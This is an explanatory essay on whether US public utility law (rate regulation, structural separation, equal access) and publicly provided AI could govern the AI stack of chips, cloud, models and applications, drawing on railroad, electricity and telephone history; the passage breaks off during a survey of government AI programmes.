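# Public utility regulation and public AI as models for governing AI

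## What public utility regulation is and where it came from

A public utility is a business that supplies an essential service and has special legal duties, such as serving everyone who applies and charging fair prices. Electricity, water and telephone companies are familiar examples. In the United States, this branch of law developed around grain warehouses and railroads in the nineteenth century, spread to power and communications in the twentieth, and lost much of its reach after the 1970s. Over the last decade, a group of American legal scholars has revived it as the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law). Some of them now want to apply this law to artificial intelligence (AI) and the computing behind it. A related proposal would have public bodies supply AI themselves, as many cities supply water.

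The word "utility" also has a looser, commercial sense. On 11 March 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an infrastructure conference in Washington that intelligence would become a utility "like electricity or water", which people would buy from OpenAI "on a meter". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, which reports the remarks, explains that the meter would count tokens, the small units of text that a model processes and generates. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his stated goal was to make AI "too cheap to meter". Altman was describing a standard product, billed by use and sold at a low price. Legal utility status imposes duties on the seller, which his description did not include. A power company, for example, has to connect any household in its territory that pays its bills, and it usually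 cannot raise its rates until a public commission approves.

### The AI stack

Anyone who wants to regulate AI as a utility has to say which business they mean, because several help produce a single chatbot answer. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania of Berkeley and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt, gives the example of one of them asking ChatGPT for a joke about AI. ChatGPT is an application, and it drew on a model, GPT-4. GPT-4 ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, which rents out processing power and storage from large data centres. Azure's computers needed chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured.

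The industry calls these four layers (chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications) the AI stack. The application layer looks competitive, with new products appearing all the time, but the lower layers have few suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman collected estimates from 2023 that put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors, the main type of chip for training models, between 80 and 95 percent. One Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines needed for the smallest chips, which cost up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

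The model layer is harder to describe because it includes data, models and the means of accessing them. Developers can download some models from public hubs and alter them. They can access others only through an application programming interface (API), which lets an outside program send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines. The whole stack depends on older utilities. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt, told a Senate subcommittee that data centres need electricity, water and fibre-optic cable (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). AI companies are therefore already large customers of these utilities.

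### What counts as a utility

American law has treated many kinds of business as utilities. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists railroads, shipping, airlines, pipelines, the post, the telegraph, broadcasting and banking, as well as wharves, slaughterhouses, property insurance and blacksmiths who shod horses. Sitaraman finds that customers of these businesses mostly want the service as an input to something else, as when a farmer pays a railroad to carry wheat to market. The businesses also tend to sell services rather than goods. Customers can't stock up on train journeys or buy them second-hand from other passengers, so the provider keeps power over each customer. Something also usually weakens competition.

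Competition is weak for different reasons in different industries. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several could. Suppose the gas mains under a town of 10,000 households cost $1 million a year to maintain. A single company has to recover $100 from each household. Two companies with parallel mains and half the customers each would have to recover $200 for the same gas. Telephone service has a network effect. A telephone is worth more the more people it can reach, so new subscribers join the biggest network even when a smaller one is better run. Some firms have a monopoly over only part of their market, like the one railroad that passes a particular mine, and others keep their customers because switching is expensive. Sitaraman also includes services that aren't much use unless their providers connect with one another, such as national post offices.

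A business did not need all of these features. Sitaraman likens the test to a family resemblance, because lawmakers reasoned by analogy from businesses already regulated as public utilities. This makes it easy to add a new industry, but hard to decide by the test alone whether one belongs, since an advocate can find some likeness between a railroad and almost any other business.

The duties that follow serve goals that Sitaraman sorts into three groups. The first is industrial policy: building infrastructure across a whole territory, keeping it running, and preventing "destructive competition", in which rivals with expensive facilities cut prices until some of them fail and service suffers. The second is fair commercial practice, which means no monopoly prices, no shoddy service and no favouritism between similar customers. The third is social and includes universal access, economic development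 and the protection of democracy from concentrated private wealth. These goals can conflict. Protecting a company from rivals may give it more confidence to build, but may also let it overcharge. Cheap service for remote farms often depends on charging city customers more than their own service costs.

### Grain, railroads and power

Ramzanali traces one of these duties, the rule that a business must treat similar customers alike, back to the Middle Ages. The modern American law starts with Chicago's grain elevators, the tall warehouses through which Midwestern wheat passed on its way east. Nine firms controlled the elevators and agreed their prices among themselves, and in 1871 Illinois capped those prices. Ira Munn and George Scott, who ran one of the elevators, refused to take out the licence the new law required and charged more than the cap. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court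 ruled against them. Chief Justice Morrison Waite, borrowing from a seventeenth-century English judge, reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control for the common good. Justice Stephen Field replied in dissent that this reasoning would let a legislature fix the price of anything. In a 1934 case about milk prices, the Court more or less conceded the point and stopped trying to define a fixed class of businesses whose prices a state may control.

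*Munn* established that a state could limit a private company's prices, but in 1886 the Court barred states from regulating interstate railroad traffic. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Small shippers had complained that railroads gave secret rebates to big ones, and that they charged more for a short trip on a line without competition than for a longer trip on a line with it. The Act required "reasonable and just" rates, banned rebates, made railroads publish their prices and set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency of its kind. The commission was a permanent body that could hear complaints, but its powers were weak. In 1897 the Court held that it could condemn a rate but could not set a new one.

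The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power to set maximum rates. It also barred railroads from carrying most goods that they had produced or had an interest in. This ban was aimed mainly at railroads that owned coal mines and could deny wagons to rival mines. It is an early example of structural separation, which bans a company from owning businesses that depend on the infrastructure it runs. Narechania and Sitaraman value such bans because they are easy to enforce. A regulator only has to find out what the company owns, whereas enforcing a duty of equal treatment requires comparing how the company serves different customers. The Supreme Court narrowed the railroad ban in 1909, when it decided that owning shares in a coal company did not by itself count as an interest in its coal.

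Cities were the first to regulate electricity and gas. A council would give a company a franchise, a contract to run wires or pipes under the streets, and would try to control the company through its terms. State commissions took over from 1907, when New York and Wisconsin passed laws that other states copied. *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (Troesken, 1994) reports that nearly thirty states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922. According to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Wisconsin's commission could fix rates, control additions to capacity and the issue of shares and bonds, and keep out new companies by refusing them a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". In exchange for protection from rivals, the utility accepted a duty to serve and a limit on its profit.

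Commissions came to set prices with a formula that is still in use:

revenue allowed = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × value of the plant)

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year to run its system, including depreciation and taxes, and has plant worth $500 million on its books. At an allowed return of 8 percent, it may collect $140 million. If it sells two billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 7 cents. The formula covers a well-run company's costs and lets it attract investors. It also gives the company a reason to build more plant than its customers need, because profit grows with the value of the plant.

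Troesken's history of gas in Chicago shows how messy a city's move from competition to a commission could be. Two main companies supplied the city until a new process, water gas, made gasworks much cheaper to build. Six more companies organised between 1881 and 1885, and the price of a thousand cubic feet fell from $2.38 in 1881 to $1.25 in 1884. The price war pushed one company into receivership and left two others struggling with their debts. Partly because the producers lobbied for it, Illinois passed laws in 1897 that restricted entry and made mergers easier, and the companies eventually became one. Gas users and politicians protested, and in 1905 the state let the city council regulate rates. The price fell from $1.00 to 85 cents the next year. In 1913 Illinois gave the job to a state commission, which, on Troesken's reading of the evidence, the gas companies had wanted because they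 expected it to be more lenient than the council. Both sides of the later argument can find support in this history, because the price war did harm some companies, but competition lasted for nearly two decades and it took legislation to keep new companies out.

Commissions could do little for people whom no company wanted to serve. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because long lines to scattered houses were unprofitable. As part of the New Deal, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, a federal corporation that built dams and sold their electricity, with preference for towns and cooperatives. President Franklin Roosevelt also wanted it as a yardstick for judging what private companies charged. The Authority is an early example of a public option, a publicly provided service that exists alongside private ones. From 1935 another New Deal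 agency, the Rural Electrification Administration, lent money at low interest, mostly to customer-owned cooperatives. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had power.

### Telephones and the lessons for AI

Rules of equal service reached telecommunications almost at once. When Samuel Morse set up a telegraph company in 1846, its bylaws included the rule that "the first to come shall be first served", with exceptions for government messages in emergencies. According to Ramzanali's testimony, New York put that rule into a statute in 1848, and it later applied to telephones too. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding "or telephone" wherever the law said "telegraph". AT&T, which came to run most of the American telephone system, pressed for state regulation because it wanted to end competition between telephone companies. The Communications Act of 1934 put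 interstate telephone service under a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and made it national policy to offer service, as far as possible, to everyone at reasonable charges.

For decades AT&T fought to keep other companies' equipment off its network. The FCC ended that in 1968 with its decision on the Carterfone, a device that connected telephones to two-way radios. The ruling did much to make possible the answering machines, fax machines and modems that followed. AT&T kept its monopoly over most calls until an antitrust suit led to a settlement in 1982. Under the settlement, it gave up its local telephone companies but kept its long-distance and equipment businesses, which separated the local lines from the services that depended on them.

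The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to bring competition to local lines too. Each company had to connect its network with those of its rivals, so that customers of even the smallest could call everyone. Customers could also keep their numbers when they switched companies. The results were mixed. Thirty years later, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, concluded in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) that "scale won." He wrote that mergers had reassembled much of the old AT&T, and that local cable operators had combined into a couple of national companies.

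Wheeler still thinks the Act is the right model for AI. He would regulate how dominant companies behave rather than the technology itself. He would start with fair access to computing power and models, then add safety audits and other measures once access is open. Ramzanali draws three lessons from telecoms: AI model providers should not discriminate between similar customers, local governments should share control over data centres and receive a fee for them, and Congress should investigate the financing of the AI boom before a crash.

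### The case against the record

Until the 1960s most economists assumed that utility regulation kept prices down. George Stigler and Claire Friedland of the University of Chicago tested this assumption in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962). About a third of the states still had no electricity commission around 1920, so the study could compare prices in regulated and unregulated states in the early 1920s, adjusting for income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices were less than 5 percent lower in regulated states, and the difference was not statistically significant. Stigler and Friedland suggested that customers and capital could move too easily for a commission to have much influence over prices.

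The result that made the study famous was partly a mistake. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, reran the main calculations on the original data and reported in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that Stigler and Friedland had miscoded regulated states and used the wrong kind of logarithm. Both errors shrank the estimated effect of regulation. With them corrected, regulation appeared to cut prices by about a fourth and raise output by more than half. The corrected figure is still statistically weak, so these data do not show whether regulation worked.

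Gregg Jarrell also pointed out in 1978 that most companies in the "unregulated" states operated under city franchises, so the study had compared state regulation with city regulation rather than with no regulation. According to Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, Jarrell found that states with low electricity prices adopted commissions earlier, and that prices in those states then fell more slowly than elsewhere. He took this as a sign that the companies had wanted the commissions, much as Chicago's gas producers had.

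Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulator, and Stigler proposed a theory of it in 1971. Each customer loses only a little from a high price, so they have no good reason to study rate cases or organise against them. The few companies that benefit gain a great deal, find it easy to organise, and can offer politicians votes, donations and later jobs, so they tend to win. Peltzman and Gary Becker later widened the theory to let regulators serve other groups too, and Stigler came to accept that. A 1972 survey of the evidence, which Peltzman cites, found that regulation did little in industries that were already monopolies and raised prices in industries that would otherwise have been competitive.

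Airlines were a competitive industry with high prices under regulation. From 1938 the federal government decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Its Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major carrier in forty years, according to The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026). In the early 1970s the board refused for five years to consider any request for a route change, according to *The Passing of the Public Utility Concept*. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its authority and charged roughly half as much for trips of similar length. Congress removed the controls on airline routes and fares in 1978 and loosened those on trucks and railroads in 1980. Air fares fell after inflation over the following decades, although mergers eventually left four airlines with most of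 the domestic traffic.

Opponents of AI regulation now use the airline board as a warning. In a Vindicator column, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson criticizes the outside audits that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants Congress to require. He argues that they are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a startup cannot. Audits are safety rules, not utility rules, but the same worry applies to any licence or filing that costs a small firm as much as a large one.

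Sitaraman answers that critics who allege capture often mistake one of the law's purposes for a corruption of it. Building the industry was a goal from the start, and rules that serve that goal will help companies. A power company with exclusive rights to its territory could borrow for thirty years against plant it could never move, and city councils had given investors reason to fear that rates would drop as soon as the plant was built. This is a fair point against critics who treat any benefit to business as proof of capture. It also implies that protected companies should have built more, which researchers can check.

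The best test for electricity counts against the idea that state commissions raised investment by letting prices stay high enough to pay for new plant. A 2012 study by Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson, which Knowledge Problem summarises, examined investment in generating capacity from 1902 to 1937. It found that private utilities under state commissions invested more slowly, even after allowing for their existing capacity. Data for the period are thin, and Peltzman's corrected figures, though weak, suggest that output grew. Still, the clearest success in building lines where private companies had not came from the public lenders and cooperatives that brought electricity to farms.

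## Applying utility rules to private AI and cloud companies

Legislatures have mostly imposed utility duties where competition was weak, so the case for imposing them on AI companies depends on how much competition those companies face. Narechania addressed this in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, published in 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. In machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, software learns patterns from data. Narechania claimed only that some applications of it may be natural monopolies, chiefly those that are expensive to develop and have strong network effects.

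### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

The argument about costs starts from the difference between training a model and using it. A developer pays for training once, however many customers follow. Answering each question afterwards, a step that engineers call inference, costs very little. Costs of this kind can be subadditive, which means that one firm can produce the whole output for less than two firms that divide it:

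C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

If training costs F and each answer costs c, one company spends F + cQ on Q answers. Two companies that split the same customers together spend 2F + cQ, because each has to train a model. Narechania also argued that a popular product collects more data from its users, which its developer can use to improve the product and attract more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training is expensive and use is cheap, but reply that what matters is the training cost relative to the whole market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and suggest that inference for ChatGPT's users costs something like $5 billion. On these rough figures, a second company with its own training run would raise the cost of serving the market from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by about 17 percent. In the earlier example,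 a second set of gas mains doubled the cost. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of a second AI company, since it leaves out the research and failed experiments behind each successful model.

Catching up is also cheap. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million to match a year later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, released in late 2024. V3 far outperformed the 2023 version of GPT-4, on which OpenAI had spent more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of earlier research, but other companies can now copy the result without repeating that research.

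Other AI developers also stay close behind the leaders. Goldstein and Salib report that Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others regularly offer open models that would have been among the best in the world six months earlier. Developers of open models publish the numerical parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them.

Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, doubt that a short lead is harmless. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which successive leaders each hold a monopoly for a few months after a major release. They also warn that a lead could become permanent if models became better than people at improving models.

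The argument about user data has held up less well than the argument about costs. According to Goldstein and Salib, progress since late 2024 has come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. Developers therefore compete to build good problems and simulated environments, and records of users' chats help them little. Narechania and Sitaraman had expected data to give its holders an advantage in reinforcement learning, but they were thinking of models that learn from their users. Goldstein and Salib concede that something like user data could matter again if models have to learn from practical work, such as an electrician's. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also finds the concern about data overstated and warns that preemptive antitrust action could reduce competition.

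### How concentrated each layer is

Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated than AI models. The earlier estimates of Nvidia's market share date from 2023, and since then AMD, Intel and Google have tried to take business from it. Chip manufacturing is harder to enter. Narechania and Sitaraman report that TSMC had 58.5 percent of the contract chip-making market in 2022, and that only Samsung could also make chips as small and powerful as TSMC's.

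*Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) reports that Amazon has 29 percent of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. Estimates from 2021 and 2022 put Amazon above 30 percent, and in some cases close to 40, with Microsoft near 20. Amazon's lead may have shrunk since, but the ranking has not changed, partly because customers find it hard to leave. They may have to rewrite software and retrain staff, and some providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out. Some businesses told researchers that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch.

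The three companies' combined share is 62 percent, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) gives almost the same figure, 63 percent, for the three largest American passenger airlines. Congress ended price control for airlines in 1978 and has not restored it, so a market share of this size doesn't settle whether an industry should be a utility.

The cost of building a cloud is also ambiguous evidence of natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a description of it as "bigger than building a cellular network" and within reach only of countries and major companies. But in a natural monopoly, investors avoid building a second network because it would be wasteful, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each built a cloud. Cloud computing looks more like an oligopoly whose customers can't easily leave. Utility law has covered such industries before, and McNish (2026) criticizes economists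 for defining natural monopoly so strictly that no real industry meets the definition. He proposes a looser test with five parts.

Few companies make the leading models, but their market shares change quickly. Goldstein and Salib list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates of business spending on model APIs from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic received 40 percent of that spending, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had half.

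Narechania and Sitaraman foresaw the objection that open models would supply the missing competition. Their main reply is that an open model still runs on somebody's chips, usually in somebody's cloud, and the cloud's owner can favour its own products. They cite Amazon, which in 2019 launched a rival service based on the open-source database MongoDB and sold it to its own cloud customers. They also note that some "open" licences bar uses that would challenge the model's owner. The reply is convincing about chips and clouds, but it also implies that regulators should concentrate on those layers and treat models more lightly.

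### Separation, equal treatment and interoperability

Antitrust law already covers some of the conduct that worries these scholars, and American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* recommends that regulators rely on it. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that lawsuits take years and that the courts have narrowed the law. In one case, AT&T's rivals complained that it charged them high wholesale prices for internet lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that AT&T had no duty to sell to them at wholesale, and so no duty to set prices that left them room to compete. A cloud company could use the same pricing against an independent AI developer.

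Narechania and Sitaraman's preferred remedy is structural separation between the cloud and the layers above it. As with the railroads, they value separation mainly because it is easy to enforce. Under this remedy, Google would have to part with either its cloud business or its Gemini models. Cloud companies would then sell computing power to all kinds of users, much as power companies sell electricity. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also recommends that the dominant companies divest their clouds.

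Drafting the ban would be harder than enforcing it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing power, offer models and sell applications, and a legislator would have to decide which of these businesses to separate. All three have also invested billions in Anthropic without owning it outright. A ban that ignored such stakes would leave the same gap that the Supreme Court opened in the railroad ban in 1909. Separation can also have drawbacks. American Action Forum argues that the present structure makes cloud services cheaper and more efficient. Google's AI chips, which it developed partly for its own models, are among the few that compete with Nvidia's. A regulator might therefore leave chips and cloud together, an option that Narechania and Sitaraman accept, and separate only the models and applications.

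A separated cloud company could still overcharge some customers or turn them away. A nondiscrimination rule would require it to accept all customers and publish uniform prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider similar duties for chip suppliers during shortages, commercial data collections, and models sold through APIs.

A dispute of this kind has already occurred at the model layer. Windsurf, a startup, sold a coding tool that ran by default on an Anthropic model. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool. When reports appeared that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, and Anthropic's executives said openly that they did not want to help their main competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar users, including their own applications. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash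 AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose the same rule. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have needed a reason other than rivalry to cut off Windsurf's access.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "similar". Cloud companies privately negotiate discounts with customers who promise to spend a certain amount, and they give startups free credits. A regulator would have to tell which of these discounts reflect the lower cost of serving a steady customer and which are favours. Slower responses are even harder to prove, and a startup may not dare to complain about a supplier it can't replace. Publishing prices is also risky in a market with three large sellers, because each can see and match the others' prices without any agreement.

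Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch providers. A common API would let a company move an application from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting the code that connects them. Similar standards for clouds would let a developer train a model on one cloud and run it on another. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines. That would spread the benefits of user data, but the gain would be small if such data matter as little as Goldstein and Salib believe.

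A common interface solves only part of the switching problem. Two models can accept the same request and respond quite differently, so a developer still has to test and adjust the product after a switch. Large datasets take a long time to move, even without transfer fees. A compulsory standard may also lag behind new features. Providers would then either hold those features back or offer them outside the standard, which would make customers dependent on a single provider again.

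Europe's experience suggests that a law written for other platforms may not reach cloud services in practice. The European Union's Digital Markets Act lists cloud computing among the services it covers, but its duties apply only to companies designated as "gatekeepers". *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (Manganelli, 2026) reports that the EU had not designated any large company as a gatekeeper for its cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet were gatekeepers only for other services, such as online marketplaces and search. Manganelli blames the Act's design, which assumes a platform that brings two groups of users together, as a marketplace does with buyers and sellers, whereas a cloud company supplies services along a chain.

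### Setting prices

Rate regulation goes furthest, since a public body would decide what a cloud or model company may charge. The formula that electricity commissions use can be written with depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its working life, as a separate item:

required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × capital invested)

Consider a hypothetical cloud company that invests $10 billion in chips and spends $3 billion a year on operations. It sells 2 billion chip-hours a year, the output of about 228,000 chips running without a break. The regulator allows a return of 8 percent, which for simplicity applies to the full initial investment every year. (Real commissions apply it to the value left after depreciation.)

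| | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Depreciation | $2.00 billion | $3.33 billion |
| Return at 8 percent | $0.80 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Required revenue | $5.80 billion | $7.13 billion |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.90 | about $3.57 |

A disagreement about two years of chip life therefore changes the price by 23 percent, whereas the same disagreement about a hydroelectric dam would hardly change the price. Nobody knows in advance how long a chip will be worth running, because that depends on how good the next ones are. Companies revised their estimates in opposite directions in early 2025, when Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, and Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half.

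If the commission assumes the chips will last five years and they are obsolete after three, the company has recovered only $6 billion of its $10 billion, and either shareholders or customers must bear the rest. If it assumes three years and the chips last five, early customers will have paid for equipment that later customers use. An hour of computing is also an unstable unit of sale, because newer chips can do more in that time. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate that Nvidia's H100 chip performed three times as well as its predecessor.

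The formula's bias towards building too much would carry over to data centres. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this bias arises when a company's allowed return is higher than what it pays to raise money. If the hypothetical company can raise money at 6 percent, each additional $1 billion of chips brings it $20 million a year above its financing cost, as long as the commission accepts the purchase. If it pays programmers to get more work out of its existing chips, it recovers their salaries and earns nothing extra. This would be an awkward incentive for an industry where better software has done so much to reduce costs. Commissions can refuse to count wasteful purchases, but they would have to judge which data centres were wasteful while demand was still changing. They can also set prices several years ahead and let the company keep any savings, although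 this requires forecasting how fast costs will fall.

Goldstein and Salib also object, more broadly, that utility regulation would hurt innovation. Under utility regulation as they define it, the government accepts one dominant company and controls its prices and quality. They think this would be a disaster for AI because even experts can't predict which research will succeed, and many companies need to make large bets, most of which will fail. Companies pay for those bets with temporary profits, which followers soon compete away. This is a strong argument against setting the price of models, but a weaker one against separation or equal access, neither of which requires a protected monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that such rules helped innovation on the internet, where network providers had to carry other companies' applications on equal terms.

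### Objections to the duties themselves

Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common criticism that AI changes too fast to regulate. They argue that the products change quickly but the organisation of the supply chain is fairly stable, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves. Later figures support them on the cloud, where the same three companies still lead in the same order. Their argument fits models less well, since OpenAI lost nearly half of its share of API spending in two years. A rule that names the dominant model developers could therefore be out of date before a court finishes reviewing it.

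A duty to serve everyone might also conflict with safety. A model provider may want to refuse a customer who seems to be planning a cyberattack, or to offer a model with strong hacking capabilities only to people who defend networks. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that providers may refuse terrorists and criminal groups and may slow down spammers. Ramzanali would also make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do. Equal treatment applies only once a company sells access to someone, so it doesn't require the company to release a model.

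Refusals of access are hard to judge when they serve both safety and the developer's business interests. A developer might release a powerful model to a few trusted partners, including companies in which it has invested, and describe everyone else as a risk. The regulator could require written criteria and apply them to the developer's own applications too. It would still need staff who understood the danger well enough to recognise a pretext, and a wrongly admitted customer could do damage before an appeal ended. Electricity commissions have rarely had to make this kind of judgement when a household wants a connection.

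Forced access may conflict with the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. An AI developer could argue that it does something similar when it trains a model to give some answers and refuse others, and that the government can't make it supply this expression to customers it rejects. Courts have only begun to consider the point. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

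Supporters of access rules have precedents too. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied federal funds to universities whose law schools turned away military recruiters, because the law governed what the schools did rather than what they said. Ten years later a federal appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block or slow lawful traffic, because the providers mainly carry other people's messages. Cloud companies do much the same, so access rules for the cloud would probably survive a similar challenge. Rules for models are more vulnerable, especially if they go beyond price and service and affect what a model may refuse to answer.

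### Datasets as infrastructure

All these tools concern who may use a service and on what terms. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen argues that this focus is too narrow for the very large datasets behind AI models. She thinks these datasets are becoming infrastructure in their own right, and compares a set of mapping data with a road. The road's owner controls the traffic on it, while the owner of the mapping data can redirect people and vehicles across a whole region and steer them away from certain places.

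Technology companies built many such datasets by tracking people's behaviour. They give app and website developers free software for functions such as maps and logins, and the software sends user data back to the companies. The companies use this data to target advertising and choose what people see, which encourages people to post certain kinds of material. This affects models trained on content from the public internet. Cohen connects this history with two familiar faults in AI systems: presenting invented information as fact and sometimes producing antisocial material.

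An equal-access rule would let more developers train on the same flawed data. Cohen points out that energy and water regulation has similarly struggled to address where supplies come from and how systems are laid out, because its rules were mostly about access. Her framework would restrict dataset-building methods that distort or waste, encourage more democratic ones, and have companies disclose how they build their datasets. It would address problems that separation and price rules do not, but it would also require regulators to judge the content of training data, which is far more contentious than checking who owns a cloud company.

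## AI provided or owned by the public

Separation, equal access and price control would all leave AI companies and their machines privately owned. Some of the same scholars, and a growing number of politicians, also want the public to provide AI or to own part of the companies that do. "Public AI" and "public ownership" can each refer to several arrangements, which differ in who owns the machines, who decides how to use them and who gets any profit.

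| Arrangement | Owner of the machines | Who decides their use | Who gets the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public option | A public body | The public body | The public body, though it may sell at cost |
| Government purchase | A private supplier | The government, within the limits of its contract | The supplier |
| Public shareholding | The company | Directors whom all the shareholders elect | All shareholders, including the public |
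| Nationalisation | The government | The government | The government |

A public option competes with private companies, whereas nationalisation takes them over. Few people propose nationalising AI companies, although Charles Jennings did in Politico in 2023. One obstacle in the United States is the price, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders values half of the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Buying all of them would therefore cost about $14 trillion, or roughly two years of federal spending.

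Buying is much quicker for a government, since the supplier already has the machines. But the government controls only what its contract covers, and its money may strengthen companies that already dominate the market. Vendors now sell "sovereign AI" packages to countries that want to depend less on foreign technology. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* raises the possibility that some of these packages only move the dependence elsewhere or entrench it.

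A government that buys shares in an AI company gets dividends and votes, but no computers of its own. If it owns a tenth of the shares, it gets a tenth of the dividends and usually a tenth of the votes, which may not be enough to change any decision.

### How a public option is meant to work

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public AI, argues in a white paper that businesses will soon depend on large AI models much as they depend on electricity. A public option would give them a provider to fall back on if private companies raised their prices, let quality decline or went offline. The coalition calls this a "price and quality floor", although "ceiling" would be more accurate for price. If a public data centre rented out chips at cost, for $2.75 an hour, a private company charging $4 for the same service would lose customers until it cut its price or offered something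 better.

That only works if the public centre has room for the customers who want to switch. If it can serve only 1 percent of the market, it fills up, and everyone else goes on paying $4. The Tennessee Valley Authority could serve as a yardstick for private electricity prices partly because it supplied a whole region.

Size matters less when a public option serves people the market neglects. Swedish researchers built the model GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was initially poor at Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. Singapore's government offers SEA-LION, a family of models that works in eleven Southeast Asian languages. The white paper also suggests a public medical AI, on the theory that hospitals would share patient data more readily with a public body than with a company.

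### Competing definitions

Advocates of public AI disagree about how public it has to be. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) define it as models that anyone can use and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. They present public AI as a complement to regulation as well as an alternative. They argue that officials who have built an AI system will understand it better than officials who have only written rules for one. They also see a serious risk that a public model that can't compete with private ones will end up with no users.

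The 2024 white paper instead sets three conditions. "Public access" means everyone can use the system free or at cost. "Public accountability" means the public has ultimate control over it. The third condition, "permanent public goods", requires lasting funds and protection against a private owner who might later close the system off. This definition is looser about who runs the system, so a nonprofit could qualify, but stricter about whether the system will stay public. It excludes a government programme that may lose its budget next year, which the 2023 definition would include.

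In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) count any government effort to develop chips, computing, models or applications as public AI, whether or not the public can use the result. They exclude open-source projects without government backing.

### What governments have built

Using that definition, Sitaraman and Parek surveyed the programmes of nine governments up to the spring of 2025 and found four models. The first, outsourced provision, amounts to government purchasing. India's government arranged access to more than 18,000 AI chips from ten companies, which own the chips and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. The programme gives priority to the lowest bidders, and critics worry that this rewards companies for supplying old chips. However, the prices are below the world level and the suppliers' other customers may now ask for the same, so a large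 buyer can put some pressure on prices without owning the chips.

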